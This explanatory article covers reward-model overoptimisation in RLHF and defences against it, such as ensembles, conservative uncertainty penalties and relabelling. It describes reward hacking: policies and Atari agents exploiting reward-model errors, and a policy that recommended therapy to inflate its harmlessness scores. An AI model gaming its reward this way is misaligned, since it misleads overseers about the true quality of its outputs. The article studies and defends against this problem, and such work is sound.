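# Reward-model ensembles, weight averaging and on-policy relabelling as defences against distribution shift

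## How a reward model is trained and used

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and gives the response a single score. Developers train it on preference data, which people or other AI systems produce by comparing responses and picking the better one. Developers then use the reward model's scores to steer a language model towards responses that people would prefer. This method is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers first tried on simulated robots and Atari games and later applied to language models.

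Training a language model against a reward model is vulnerable to distribution shift. The reward model learns from one set of responses, but the language model's responses change during training, so the reward model soon has to score text unlike anything in its training data. Some of those scores will be too high, and further training makes the overrated responses more common. Researchers have proposed several defences, all of which modify the same basic pipeline.

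RLHF is no longer the only way to supply a reward. For mathematics and code, developers often use a program that checks the answer or runs the tests. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that such checkers need problems with an accessible correct answer. A learned reward model also covers tasks without such an answer, such as writing a summary or giving advice.

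### From demonstrations to a reward model

The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into the instruction-following model InstructGPT. The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). About 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts paired with such responses. The later steps all build on the resulting SFT model.

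Labellers next produced the preference data by ranking between four and nine model responses from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 preference pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) instead had labellers pick the best of four options, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) showed them two summaries of a Reddit post at a time. Language models can also act as labellers. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 assistant for which a language model labelled harmlessness and people labelled helpfulness.

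The InstructGPT researchers built the reward model by taking an SFT model, removing the final layer that produces word probabilities, and training the network to output one number instead. They then optimised the policy (the language model in training, viewed as a distribution over responses to a prompt) using that number as the reward, on about 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels.

Developers can repeat the labelling and optimisation steps as often as their budget allows. Ouyang and colleagues, however, drew most of their comparisons from SFT models and only some from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. Their reward model was therefore trained on plenty of text from SFT models but much less of the kind it would later have to score.

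### The Bradley–Terry model

To fit scores to comparisons, researchers need a rule that connects the two. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂, it reads

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward model's score. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as the gap widens. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the label the labeller actually gave. If y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the other, the loss for the pair is

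−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

Suppose the reward model scores two responses 1.5 and 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that a labeller prefers the first is σ(1) ≈ 0.73. If the labeller does prefer it, the loss is −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31. If the labeller prefers the second, the loss is −log 0.27 ≈ 1.31, and the gradient on the two scores is about 2.7 times as large, in the opposite direction. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin has little effect on training, because at a gap of 5, for example, the loss is below 0.01 and the gradient is similarly small.

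The score gap is thus the log-odds of preference. If 73 labellers in 100 choose the first response, the average loss is lowest at a gap of log(73/27), or about 1. The loss depends only on gaps, so adding the same constant to every score does not change it. Ouyang and colleagues chose the constant that gave the human demonstrations an average score of zero.

On InstructGPT's data, reward models predicted the choices of labellers from their own training group 72.4% of the time, and those of labellers outside the group 69.6% of the time. The labellers themselves agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found that two of their own researchers comparing the same summaries agreed 73% of the time. Much of the apparent error is therefore noise in the labels, so it is hard to tell from accuracy alone how much the reward model has got wrong.

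### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-n sampling, which doesn't change the language model's parameters. The SFT model generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one.

This still amounts to a new policy, since high-scoring responses now come out more often. Researchers use the KL divergence to measure how far a policy π has moved from the SFT model. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)) over responses drawn from π, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. A divergence of 1.8 nats means the new policy gives its own responses, on geometric average, about six times the probability that the SFT model gave them (e^1.8 ≈ 6).

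For best-of-n there is a simple formula. Replace each response's score by its rank u among everything the SFT model might generate, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a single random response u is uniform, and for the best of n it has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density, which equals log n + (n − 1)·E[log u]. Since E[log u] is −1/n here, the result is

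KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

That gives about 1.8 nats for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 8.4 for n = 12,500. Each further nat requires nearly three times as many samples. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) stopped at n = 12,500, where generating and scoring the responses to 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on A100 graphics processors.

The derivation of the formula assumes that no two samples are identical, but Stiennon and colleagues gave the result as exact and many later papers repeated it. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. As n increases, the formula grows without limit, but the actual divergence cannot exceed log 2 ≈ 0.69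 nats, its value when the policy always returns the good output. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound in a different way and extends it to other measures of divergence.

The formula's error is small for ordinary prose. Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the SFT model's most likely response. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 10^(−30), so the error is negligible even at n = 12,500 if no response is much more likely than that. The error can matter when answers are short or nearly fixed.

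### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

The other way to use the scores is to change the policy itself. Most of the work discussed here does this with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. In outline, the policy generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and another network, the value function, estimates the expected score. PPO then raises the probability of the tokens in responses that score above the estimate and lowers it for those that score below, keeping each update small. After thousands of updates, the policy produces high-scoring responses without needing to sample n of them.

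Nothing in that loop keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model learned, so researchers subtract a penalty. The full reward for a response is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)),

and its average is the expected score minus β times the KL divergence. If the policy has made a response 20 times as likely as it was under the SFT model, then with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.1 × log 20 ≈ 0.3. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, implementations usually spread this penalty over the tokens of the response, while the reward model's score arrives only at the end.

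Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it keeps the outputs close to those in the reward model's training data. The policy that maximises the penalised reward is π(y|x) ∝ π_SFT(y|x)·e^(r(x, y)/β), so a smaller β makes the policy more sensitive to differences in score. If two responses are equally likely under the SFT model and their scores differ by 1, the optimal policy produces the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as often as the other when β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often when β = 0.1. With β = 0.1, a modest scoring error is therefore enough to decide almost every output.

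The penalty depends only on probabilities, so it penalises a real improvement as much as an exploited error if both lie equally far from the SFT model. Coste and colleagues measured the effect of this in a simulation with small models. With a single reward model, they needed β = 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation (in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls), and at that setting the final policy was significantly worse than it could have been. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that the penalty gave no benefit over stopping training early, since true quality at any given distance from the SFT model was the same with or without it. They warned that this result could depend on their training settings.

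KL figures for PPO and best-of-n are not comparable. Stiennon and colleagues noted that labellers judged PPO and best-of-n policies with the same average reward to be about equally good, although the PPO policy had moved further from the SFT model. Some of PPO's divergence comes from changes that don't affect the reward, so a PPO run at 50 nats is not six times as optimised as best-of-n at 8 nats.

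### Simulating human judgement

To test a defence, researchers need to know the true quality of the policy's outputs at many points in training, for many reward models. Human labels are too expensive for this; the training set for Stiennon and colleagues alone took thousands of labeller hours. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained a smaller "proxy" reward model on the gold model's labels for pairs of responses, then optimised a policy against the proxy. Because the gold model can score any response at almost no cost, they could track true quality, as the simulation defines it, throughout the run.

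In the original version, the gold model had 6 billion parameters, the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion, and the dataset held 100,000 comparisons. The gold model was deliberately larger than the proxies, to mimic human preferences too complex for the reward model to capture in full. Coste and colleagues rebuilt the set-up in 2023 with openly available models, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. These models are small by current standards, and many of the founding results on defences come from experiments of this size.

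Researchers still use this simulation, now at a larger scale. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best gold score a policy could reach grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their theory implies that the KL divergence one can usefully allow grows only with the logarithm of that number. The theory assumes that researchers choose the pairs in advance, without knowing anything about the rewards, so it does not cover labels collected as the policy changes.

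The simulation leaves out the gap between labels and human intent, which matters for judging defences. Its gold model is itself a learned reward model. If the people who labelled the gold model's training data favoured answers that merely looked right, the gold model will tend to favour them too, and the simulation treats its scores as the truth. Gao and colleagues called this omission the main limitation of their work. They also warned that reward models may resemble one another more closely than they resemble people, in which case a proxy would track its gold model better than it would track human judgement.

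Gao and colleagues also left out inconsistency. They always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred, whereas human labellers disagree on about a quarter of pairs. Coste and colleagues therefore also ran their experiments with 25% of the labels wrong. Aouad and colleagues drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of them, mostly where the two responses had similar gold scores. Both methods are more realistic than perfect labels, but random errors tend to average out over a large dataset, while a bias that most labellers share does not. Tests with other sources of feedback are rarer. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) includes one experiment with labels from GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, and Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences to future work.

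### The defences

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models, and conservative versions lower the reward where the models disagree. Variants that need less compute estimate the uncertainty of a single reward model and subtract it from the reward. Weight averaging merges several fine-tuned reward models into one by averaging their parameters. On-policy relabelling collects new preference labels on the current policy's outputs and retrains the reward model on them. Importance weighting keeps the old labels but gives more weight to the pairs that resemble the current policy's outputs.

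## Why reward models fail as the policy moves away from their data

A reward model can misjudge a response for three reasons. First, many possible reward models fit a limited set of preference pairs about equally well, and training settles on one of them by chance. Second, the model may be misspecified, meaning no setting of its parameters reproduces the true reward everywhere. The setting that best fits the old responses then differs from the one that would best fit the new ones. Third, the labels may be wrong. If most labellers prefer a confident answer to a correct one, a reward model that fits their labels perfectly will score the confident answer higher.

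More data of the same kind reduces errors due to chance, but not errors due to misspecification or shared labelling mistakes. Optimisation exploits all three kinds of error because it favours responses that the reward model scores too high, whatever the cause.

### How selection exploits random errors

Suppose the SFT model generates n responses of equal quality, and the reward model scores each with an independent, normally distributed error of mean zero and standard deviation σ. The scores are right on average, but best-of-n returns the response with the largest error. That error averages about 1.77σ for n = 16 and 3.24σ for n = 1,000, so the expected score rises by that much with no change in quality.

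The KL divergence limits this effect if the errors are normally distributed. Aouad and colleagues proved that a policy K nats from its starting point can raise the average of a normally distributed reward by at most σ√(2K), and the same proof applies to normally distributed errors. For best-of-16, at 1.8 nats, the limit is 1.9σ, and for best-of-1,000, at 5.9 nats, it is 3.4σ. Best-of-n therefore exploits random errors almost as fully as any policy at the same KL divergence could.

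Real responses also differ in quality, so part of the gain in score is real. Gao and colleagues gave a formula for the size of that part. If the score s is the sum of the true quality X and an independent error Z, both normally distributed, then

E[X | s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

When quality and error have equal variance, half of any gain in score is a gain in quality. If each has a standard deviation of 1, the best of 16 responses scores about 2.5 above average, and its quality is about 1.25 above average. For the best of 1,000, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. Quality rises more slowly than the score, but it never falls. In Gao and colleagues' experiments true quality did fall, so they concluded that either the errors had a different distribution from the one assumed here or something other than independent noise was involved.

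### Misspecification: an example with response length

Suppose that true quality depends only on a response's length L in tokens and equals −(L − 100)²/100, so the ideal response has 100 tokens and a quality of 0. The SFT model's responses are spread evenly between 40 and 80 tokens. The reward model is a straight line fitted to their quality scores by least squares, which gives it a slope of +0.8 per token. Real reward models learn from comparisons, but direct quality scores keep the arithmetic simple.

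| Length | Reward model's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | −33 | −36 |
| 60 | −17 | −16 |
| 80 | −1 | −4 |
| 100 | +15 | 0 |
| 120 | +31 | −4 |
| 160 | +63 | −36 |

On the old responses, this reward model accounts for 98% of the variation in quality. It ranks every pair of different lengths correctly because quality rises with length from 40 to 80 tokens. A test on held-out SFT responses would show nothing wrong. A policy that optimises the score improves until its responses reach 100 tokens, then gets worse while its score keeps rising. At 160 tokens, its responses are as bad as the worst in the training data, and the reward model overrates them by about 99 points.

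Collecting more labels between 40 and 80 tokens does not help. Suppose there are 10,000 labels, each with random noise of standard deviation 10. The standard error of the fitted line is then 0.1 at 60 tokens and about 0.9 at 160, because the effect of an error in the slope grows with distance from the data. Four times as many labels would halve both figures but leave the 99-point error unchanged. Every random seed gives the same line, so reward models trained with different seeds would agree.

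Labels on responses of 120 to 160 tokens reverse the slope to −0.8. An equal mixture of old and new labels gives a slope of zero, so the predicted reward doesn't depend on length. The outcome depends more on which responses the labels cover than on the number of labels. A model with a squared term would have fitted the truth exactly, but developers don't know in advance which terms the truth contains.

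Answer length is a realistic choice of feature. Gao and colleagues used it to illustrate the same failure, and reported that in other experiments their optimised policies wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

### Why unlimited data may not be enough

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama put the argument in general form in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Let θ° be the reward-model parameters with the lowest expected loss on pairs from the SFT model, and θ* those with the lowest expected loss on pairs from the current policy. By definition, θ° can do no better than θ* on the current policy's pairs:

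L_policy(θ°) ≥ L_policy(θ*).

Standard RLHF trains on SFT pairs, so as the number of labels grows, its loss approaches that of θ° rather than that of θ*. In the length example, θ° is the rising line and θ* is the falling one. Standard RLHF is therefore an inconsistent estimator of θ*. The policy gradient, the direction in which training changes the policy, depends on the estimated parameters, so it is generally inconsistent too. As a result, training can miss the best policy even with unlimited labels and reinforcement learning. Importance weighting targets θ* directly.

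The argument depends on misspecification. If some setting of the parameters reproduced human preferences exactly, it would be best for both sets of pairs, and the inequality would become an equality. Language models give every possible response some probability, so unlimited SFT data would eventually cover them all. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) made the related point in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that even a lookup table could learn the correct reward with enough capacity and infinite data from the right distribution. Larger networks provide more capacity, but real datasets are still finite, and a response with probability 10^(−30) under the SFT model will never appear in one. The reward model's score for that response is therefore an extrapolation, however large the network is.

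Low average error gives little protection against distribution shift. Suppose a reward model is correct except on one kind of response, which the SFT model produces once in 10,000 times and which the reward model overrates by 10 points. Its root-mean-square error on SFT responses is √(10²/10,000) = 0.1. For a policy that always produces this kind of response, the error is 10, a hundred times as large, at a KL divergence K from the SFT model of only log 10,000 ≈ 9.2 nats. Best-of-n sampling can also select such a response, since 1,000 samples include at least one about 10% of the time, and 10,000 samples about 63%. If the errors had been normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ, the limit σ√(2K) would have kept the average overrating below 0.5.

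By a standard inequality, the average size of the error on the policy's responses is always at most the root-mean-square error on the training data multiplied by √(1 + χ²). Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the policy's distribution from the training distribution, which gives great weight to responses the policy has made much more common. In the example, √(1 + χ²) is exactly 100, so the error equals the bound. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) uses the same divergence and separates the shift in prompts from the shift in responses.

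Regret is how much less true reward a policy gets than the best available policy. If the overrated response in the example is poor, the policy that maximises the reward model's score has high regret, even though the model's training error is tiny. Fluri and colleagues showed in 2025 that low training error does not guarantee low regret.

### How true quality rises and falls

Gao and colleagues measured the whole course of overoptimisation in their 2022 simulation with small models. They expressed the gain in gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n the fitted curve is

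R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it is

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The square root is used because, for small changes to a policy, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change while the reward grows in proportion to it, as Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) noted in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Early in training, reward plotted against d should therefore be close to a straight line.

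In both formulas, α controls the early rise and β the later decline. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that value, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak. Its formula implies an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues did not expect it to hold at the very start of training.

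Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the new results followed the curve. For reinforcement learning, they could use one value of α for reward models of every size, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. With a larger reward model, therefore, the early gains changed little, but the decline came later and was gentler.

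The amount of data mattered too. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. Policy size had less effect than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence as a 1.2-billion-parameter one, with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores.

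Gao and colleagues attributed the loss of early gains mainly to selection on noise, and the decline that β measures mainly to responses outside the reward model's training distribution. This fits the two worked examples above, but it is an interpretation of the curves, because the experiments did not vary the two causes separately. The simulation had no wrong labels, so they did not contribute to either effect.

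The curves are averages, and single prompts can behave very differently. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest among 10 responses. Among 100, the highest-scoring response was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score nearly four times the sponge's but a much lower gold score. Among 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge.

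Later work found similar curves in other settings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d, the best-of-n form, fitted about equally well, so the logarithm in the reinforcement-learning formula is not firmly established. They also found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

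More data raises the peak gold score only slowly. In the 2026 study by Aouad and colleagues, the peak grew with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) only from about 2.5 to 3.6. For the smallest proxy, a fit to log M was almost as good (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), but fits to M and √M were far worse. Aouad and colleagues reweighted or selected from 8,192 stored responses per prompt and trained no policy. Their optimisation was therefore limited to text the original model had already produced, while reinforcement learning can go beyond it.

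### Frozen reward models in Atari games

An earlier experiment shows what happens when the reward model stops learning. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine Atari games without showing them the score. An annotator compared short clips of play, and a reward model learned from the comparisons. The annotator received new clips from the improving agent throughout training. The full labelling schedule used 6,800 labels per game.

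They then took the reward model from the most successful run on each game, froze it, and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model kept learning, even though its own reward model was fully trained from the start. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward climbed while the true score collapsed.

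The frozen reward model had received labels throughout another agent's successful run, but the new agent still found behaviour that those labels did not cover. Wrong labels are an unlikely explanation, because most of the experiments used an automatic annotator that followed the true game score. The published training curves show one run per game, so they illustrate the failure but not how often it occurs. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models. When labelling continued, performance sometimes dropped temporarily, then recovered as new labels corrected the fault.

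Leike and colleagues reproduced this result in their discussion of reward modelling and argued that distribution shift is a more serious problem for the reward model than for the policy. If the reward model is intact, developers can sometimes repair the policy with further training, but if the reward model is broken, they have no reliable signal to train the policy on. The reward model also needs to be right about behaviour the agent has never tried, to steer it towards good options and away from bad ones. They called exploitation of the reward model possibly the greatest weakness of reward modelling.

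### Accuracy and calibration on unfamiliar text

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) changed the text directly, without training a policy. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, they took a small open reward model trained partly on English summaries and translated the source texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. They measured the model's accuracy and its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its actual accuracy.

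| Text translated | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompts only | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Responses only | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar responses hurt the reward model far more than unfamiliar prompts, and responses are what policy training changes. To vary the size of the shift, LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. When they altered the responses lightly, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. When they altered them heavily, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original text. The danger thus lies just outside the training data, where a policy goes first. This evidence comes from one small model, and neither translation nor random word changes closely resemble the way optimisation changes a policy's responses.

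LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar text with an energy score, −log(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the reward scores of the two responses in a pair. High energy should indicate text unlike the training data. Given one pair with translated responses and one original pair, the method assigned higher energy to the translated pair about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The formula also gives low energy to responses with high reward scores, so during policy training, a response that the policy found by pushing the score up will look familiar even if the score is wrong.

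A reward model's accuracy can fall as the policy improves even without distribution shift, because better responses are harder to tell apart. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on labelled pairs of responses from three sources and tested it on each. It was right on 74% of pairs from their starting model, 70% of pairs from best-of-n sampling and 67% of pairs from policies trained with reinforcement learning.

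### Scoring the policy with a second reward model

Bai and colleagues devised a check that needs no new labels during policy training. They split their preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained the policy to maximise one model's scores and used the other only to score the same outputs. They did this with models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

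In every case the two scores agreed closely at first and later diverged, with the second reward model's score lower. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. Like the gap between training and test error in ordinary machine learning, the gap between the scores shows how much the first model's score depends on chance features of one half of the data.

Comparing the two reward models can't reveal errors they share. They had the same kind of architecture, the same labellers and the same range of responses, and Bai and colleagues warned that their failures might be correlated. In the length example, both halves of the data would give the same rising line, so the two scores would agree at 160 tokens and both would be 99 points too high. Although a wide gap between the scores is good evidence of overoptimisation, a narrow one is therefore only weak evidence that the policy is sound.

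Human judgements of the finished policies can reveal the remaining reward-model failures. When Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare snapshots from training, the policies had improved, but the results did not match the reward model's predictions. After further analysis, they attributed a significant part of the mismatch to distribution shift. One earlier policy had learned to recommend therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure, and its harmlessness scores were at the extreme upper end of the range in the training data. Crowdworkers collecting the harmlessness data had chosen the more harmful of two responses, so the reward model was trained on few examples of sophisticated replies to harmful requests.

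Reward models do not always fail as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps against a language-model judge whose reward was an estimated probability that the answer was correct. An answer key hidden from the judge showed which of the 25,600 sampled answers were correct. Throughout training, the average reward underestimated the true accuracy by 0.04 to 0.06. However, the optimisation pressure was mild, partly because the run was short. Also, in 57% of the groups of eight answers used for training, the answers were all right or all wrong, so the policy could learn almost nothing from those groups.

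## Scoring with several reward models and taking a cautious estimate

Averaging the scores of an ensemble reduces errors that differ from model to model. Developers can also make the estimate conservative by lowering the reward where the models disagree. A response then gets a high reward only if the models score it highly and roughly agree.

### Why caution can help

Suppose that an estimate r̂ of the true reward r comes with an uncertainty u for each response, and that the estimate is never wrong by more than u:

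|r̂(x, y) − r(x, y)| ≤ u(x, y) for every prompt x and response y.

A plain policy maximises the average of r̂. A cautious policy maximises the average of r̂ − u, the lowest value the true reward could have. Let E\*, E_c and E_p stand for averages over the responses of the best possible policy, the cautious policy and the plain policy. The regret of the cautious policy is E\*[r] − E_c[r], which splits into three terms:

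E\*[r − (r̂ − u)] + (E\*[r̂ − u] − E_c[r̂ − u]) + E_c[(r̂ − u) − r].

The first term is at most 2E\*[u], because r is at most r̂ + u. The second is zero or negative, because no policy has a higher average of r̂ − u than the cautious one. The third is zero or negative too, because r̂ − u never exceeds r. Therefore

regret of the cautious policy ≤ 2E\*[u].

For the plain policy, the same split with r̂ in place of r̂ − u gives

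regret of the plain policy ≤ E\*[u] + E_p[u].

The bound for the cautious policy depends only on how uncertain the reward estimate is for the best policy's responses. If the training data cover good responses well, the cautious policy will do well, even if the estimate is very poor elsewhere. The bound for the plain policy also includes the uncertainty for its own responses, and nothing limits that.

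For example, suppose that a familiar response has a true reward of 1, an estimate of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1, and that an unfamiliar one has a true reward of −3, an estimate of 2 and an uncertainty of 5. The plain policy picks the unfamiliar response and has a regret of 4. The cautious policy subtracts the uncertainty from each estimate, which gives 0.9 and −3, and picks the familiar one.

The argument also covers the two standard ways of using a reward model. With a KL penalty, the proof is unchanged if the penalty is included in every policy's objective. In best-of-n sampling, the true reward of the response with the highest r̂ − u is below that of the best sample by at most twice the uncertainty about that best sample.

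### Disagreement between models is not a guaranteed bound

The proof requires r̂ − u to be no higher than the true reward on the cautious policy's own responses. If it is higher for some of them, the cautious policy can exploit the remaining error just as a plain policy exploits the error of a single reward model.

The spread of an ensemble's scores does not always satisfy this condition. In the earlier example with response length, every random seed gave the same straight line, so the spread at 160 tokens was zero and subtracting it would not have changed the score, even though the error was 99 points.

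The lowest of several reward models' scores can still be too high, even when the models' errors are independent and average zero. Suppose each of five models is equally likely to overrate or underrate a response. All five overrate it with probability (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. Among 1,000 responses, about 31 will have a lowest score above the true value, and optimisation favours these responses.

Ensemble spread therefore estimates the uncertainty in the score that comes from chance features of training. It does not reliably indicate errors that the training procedure produces every time.

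### A cautious estimate with a proof

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, derived an uncertainty that does satisfy the condition with high probability, under strong assumptions. They described each response by a fixed list of d features φ, such as the output of a language model with its last layer removed. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of these features, so that only the weights have to be learned, and that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model.

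Their uncertainty depends on how well the labelled pairs cover a policy's features. Let Σ be the average of (φ₁ − φ₂)(φ₁ − φ₂)ᵀ over the labelled pairs, where φ₁ and φ₂ are the features of the two responses. Let z be the average of φ over the policy's responses, minus a fixed reference vector v. If the pairs cover every direction in feature space, the amount to subtract from the policy's estimated reward is

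f · √(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z), where f = C√((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)).

Here n is the number of labelled pairs, δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails, C is a constant, and γ depends on how large the rewards can be. When the labelled pairs do not cover some directions, Zhu and colleagues add a small constant to the diagonal of Σ so that the formula still works.

With a single feature, the formula reduces to f|z|/s, where s is the typical difference in that feature within a labelled pair. In the length example, two random responses of 40 to 80 tokens typically differ by about 16 tokens, so s is about 16. With 60 tokens as the reference, the penalty is about f for an average length of 76 tokens and about 6f for 160. Unlike ensemble spread, this penalty grows with distance from the data even if every training run gives the same answer.

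In the length example, collecting more labels reduces f in proportion to 1/√n, so the penalty at 160 tokens eventually disappears, but the 99-point error remains. The proof covers errors from having too few labels and assumes the model is otherwise correct.

The resulting guarantee has the same form as the simple bound above, and its proof uses the same three terms. Regret is at most a constant times f · √(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z), where z is now computed from the best policy's responses. Zhu and colleagues also proved that no other method can reduce the worst-case regret over all problems with a given level of coverage by more than a constant factor.

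Their example of how ordinary training fails has four actions, with true rewards of −0.9, −1.0, 0 and 0.1. Actions 1 and 2 share a feature with a true weight of −1, and actions 1 and 4 share another with a true weight of 0.1. Of the n labels, n − 1 compare action 1 with action 2, and one compares action 2 with action 3.

The labeller wrongly prefers action 2 to action 3 with probability σ(−1) ≈ 0.27. When this happens, the only evidence about the harmful feature favours it, and the training loss keeps falling as the feature's weight rises. With many labels on the other pair, actions 1 and 2, the fitted weight will usually be positive. A policy that maximises the fitted reward then picks action 1 or 2 and loses at least 1.0 compared with action 4. More comparisons of actions 1 and 2 do not help, since both have the feature. Zhu and colleagues proved that the expected regret stays at 0.1 or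 more for every n above 1, whereas the cautious method's regret shrinks as 1/√n.

The cautious method can choose action 4 even though it never appears in the data. Action 4 differs from action 3 only in the feature that also separates action 1 from action 2, and nearly all the labels give information about that feature. The labelled pairs need to cover the features of good responses, but they don't have to include the responses themselves.

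The guarantee is much weaker for neural networks. Zhu and colleagues noted that their algorithm may not be directly usable with a neural reward model. When they extended the error bound to nonlinear reward functions, one term did not shrink as labels accumulated, and they left removing it as an open problem. Ensembles are a practical substitute, but they lack the proof.

### The cost of caution

A cautious policy can miss good responses that rarely appear in the data. Suppose an unfamiliar response has a true reward of 3 and an uncertainty of 2.5, a familiar one has a true reward of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1, and both rewards are estimated correctly. Subtracting the uncertainties gives scores of 0.5 and 0.9, so the cautious policy picks the familiar response, for a regret of 2. This is within the bound of 2E\*[u], which is 5 here because the best response is itself uncertain.

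Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, described two types of reward hacking and traced both to chance in the labels. Type I is overrating poor responses that are rarely labelled, and Type II is underrating good responses that are rarely labelled. For example, if a good response appears in only one comparison and happens to lose it, training will lower its probability even if the original policy already produced it often.

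They proved that several methods of training a policy directly on preference pairs have both problems. Their examples have three possible responses and rewards between 0 and 1. In the Type I example, the labels cover the best response well, but a poor response appears rarely and can win by luck. However many labels the dataset contains, the trained policy has at least about a 10% chance of falling more than 0.15 short of the best available one. In the Type II example, the original policy is already the best available, and training has the same minimum chance of making it worse by more than 0.1.

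Rashidinejad and Tian then tested a cautious method of their own on the same two examples. It looks for a policy that does well even under unfavourable reward functions that fit the labels reasonably well. With a suitable setting, it finds the best policy in the Type I example, but in the Type II example it still loses more than 0.2, whatever the setting. Like other cautious methods, it can only be expected to do about as well as the best policy that the data cover, and the best policy in the Type II example relies on a response that the data barely cover.

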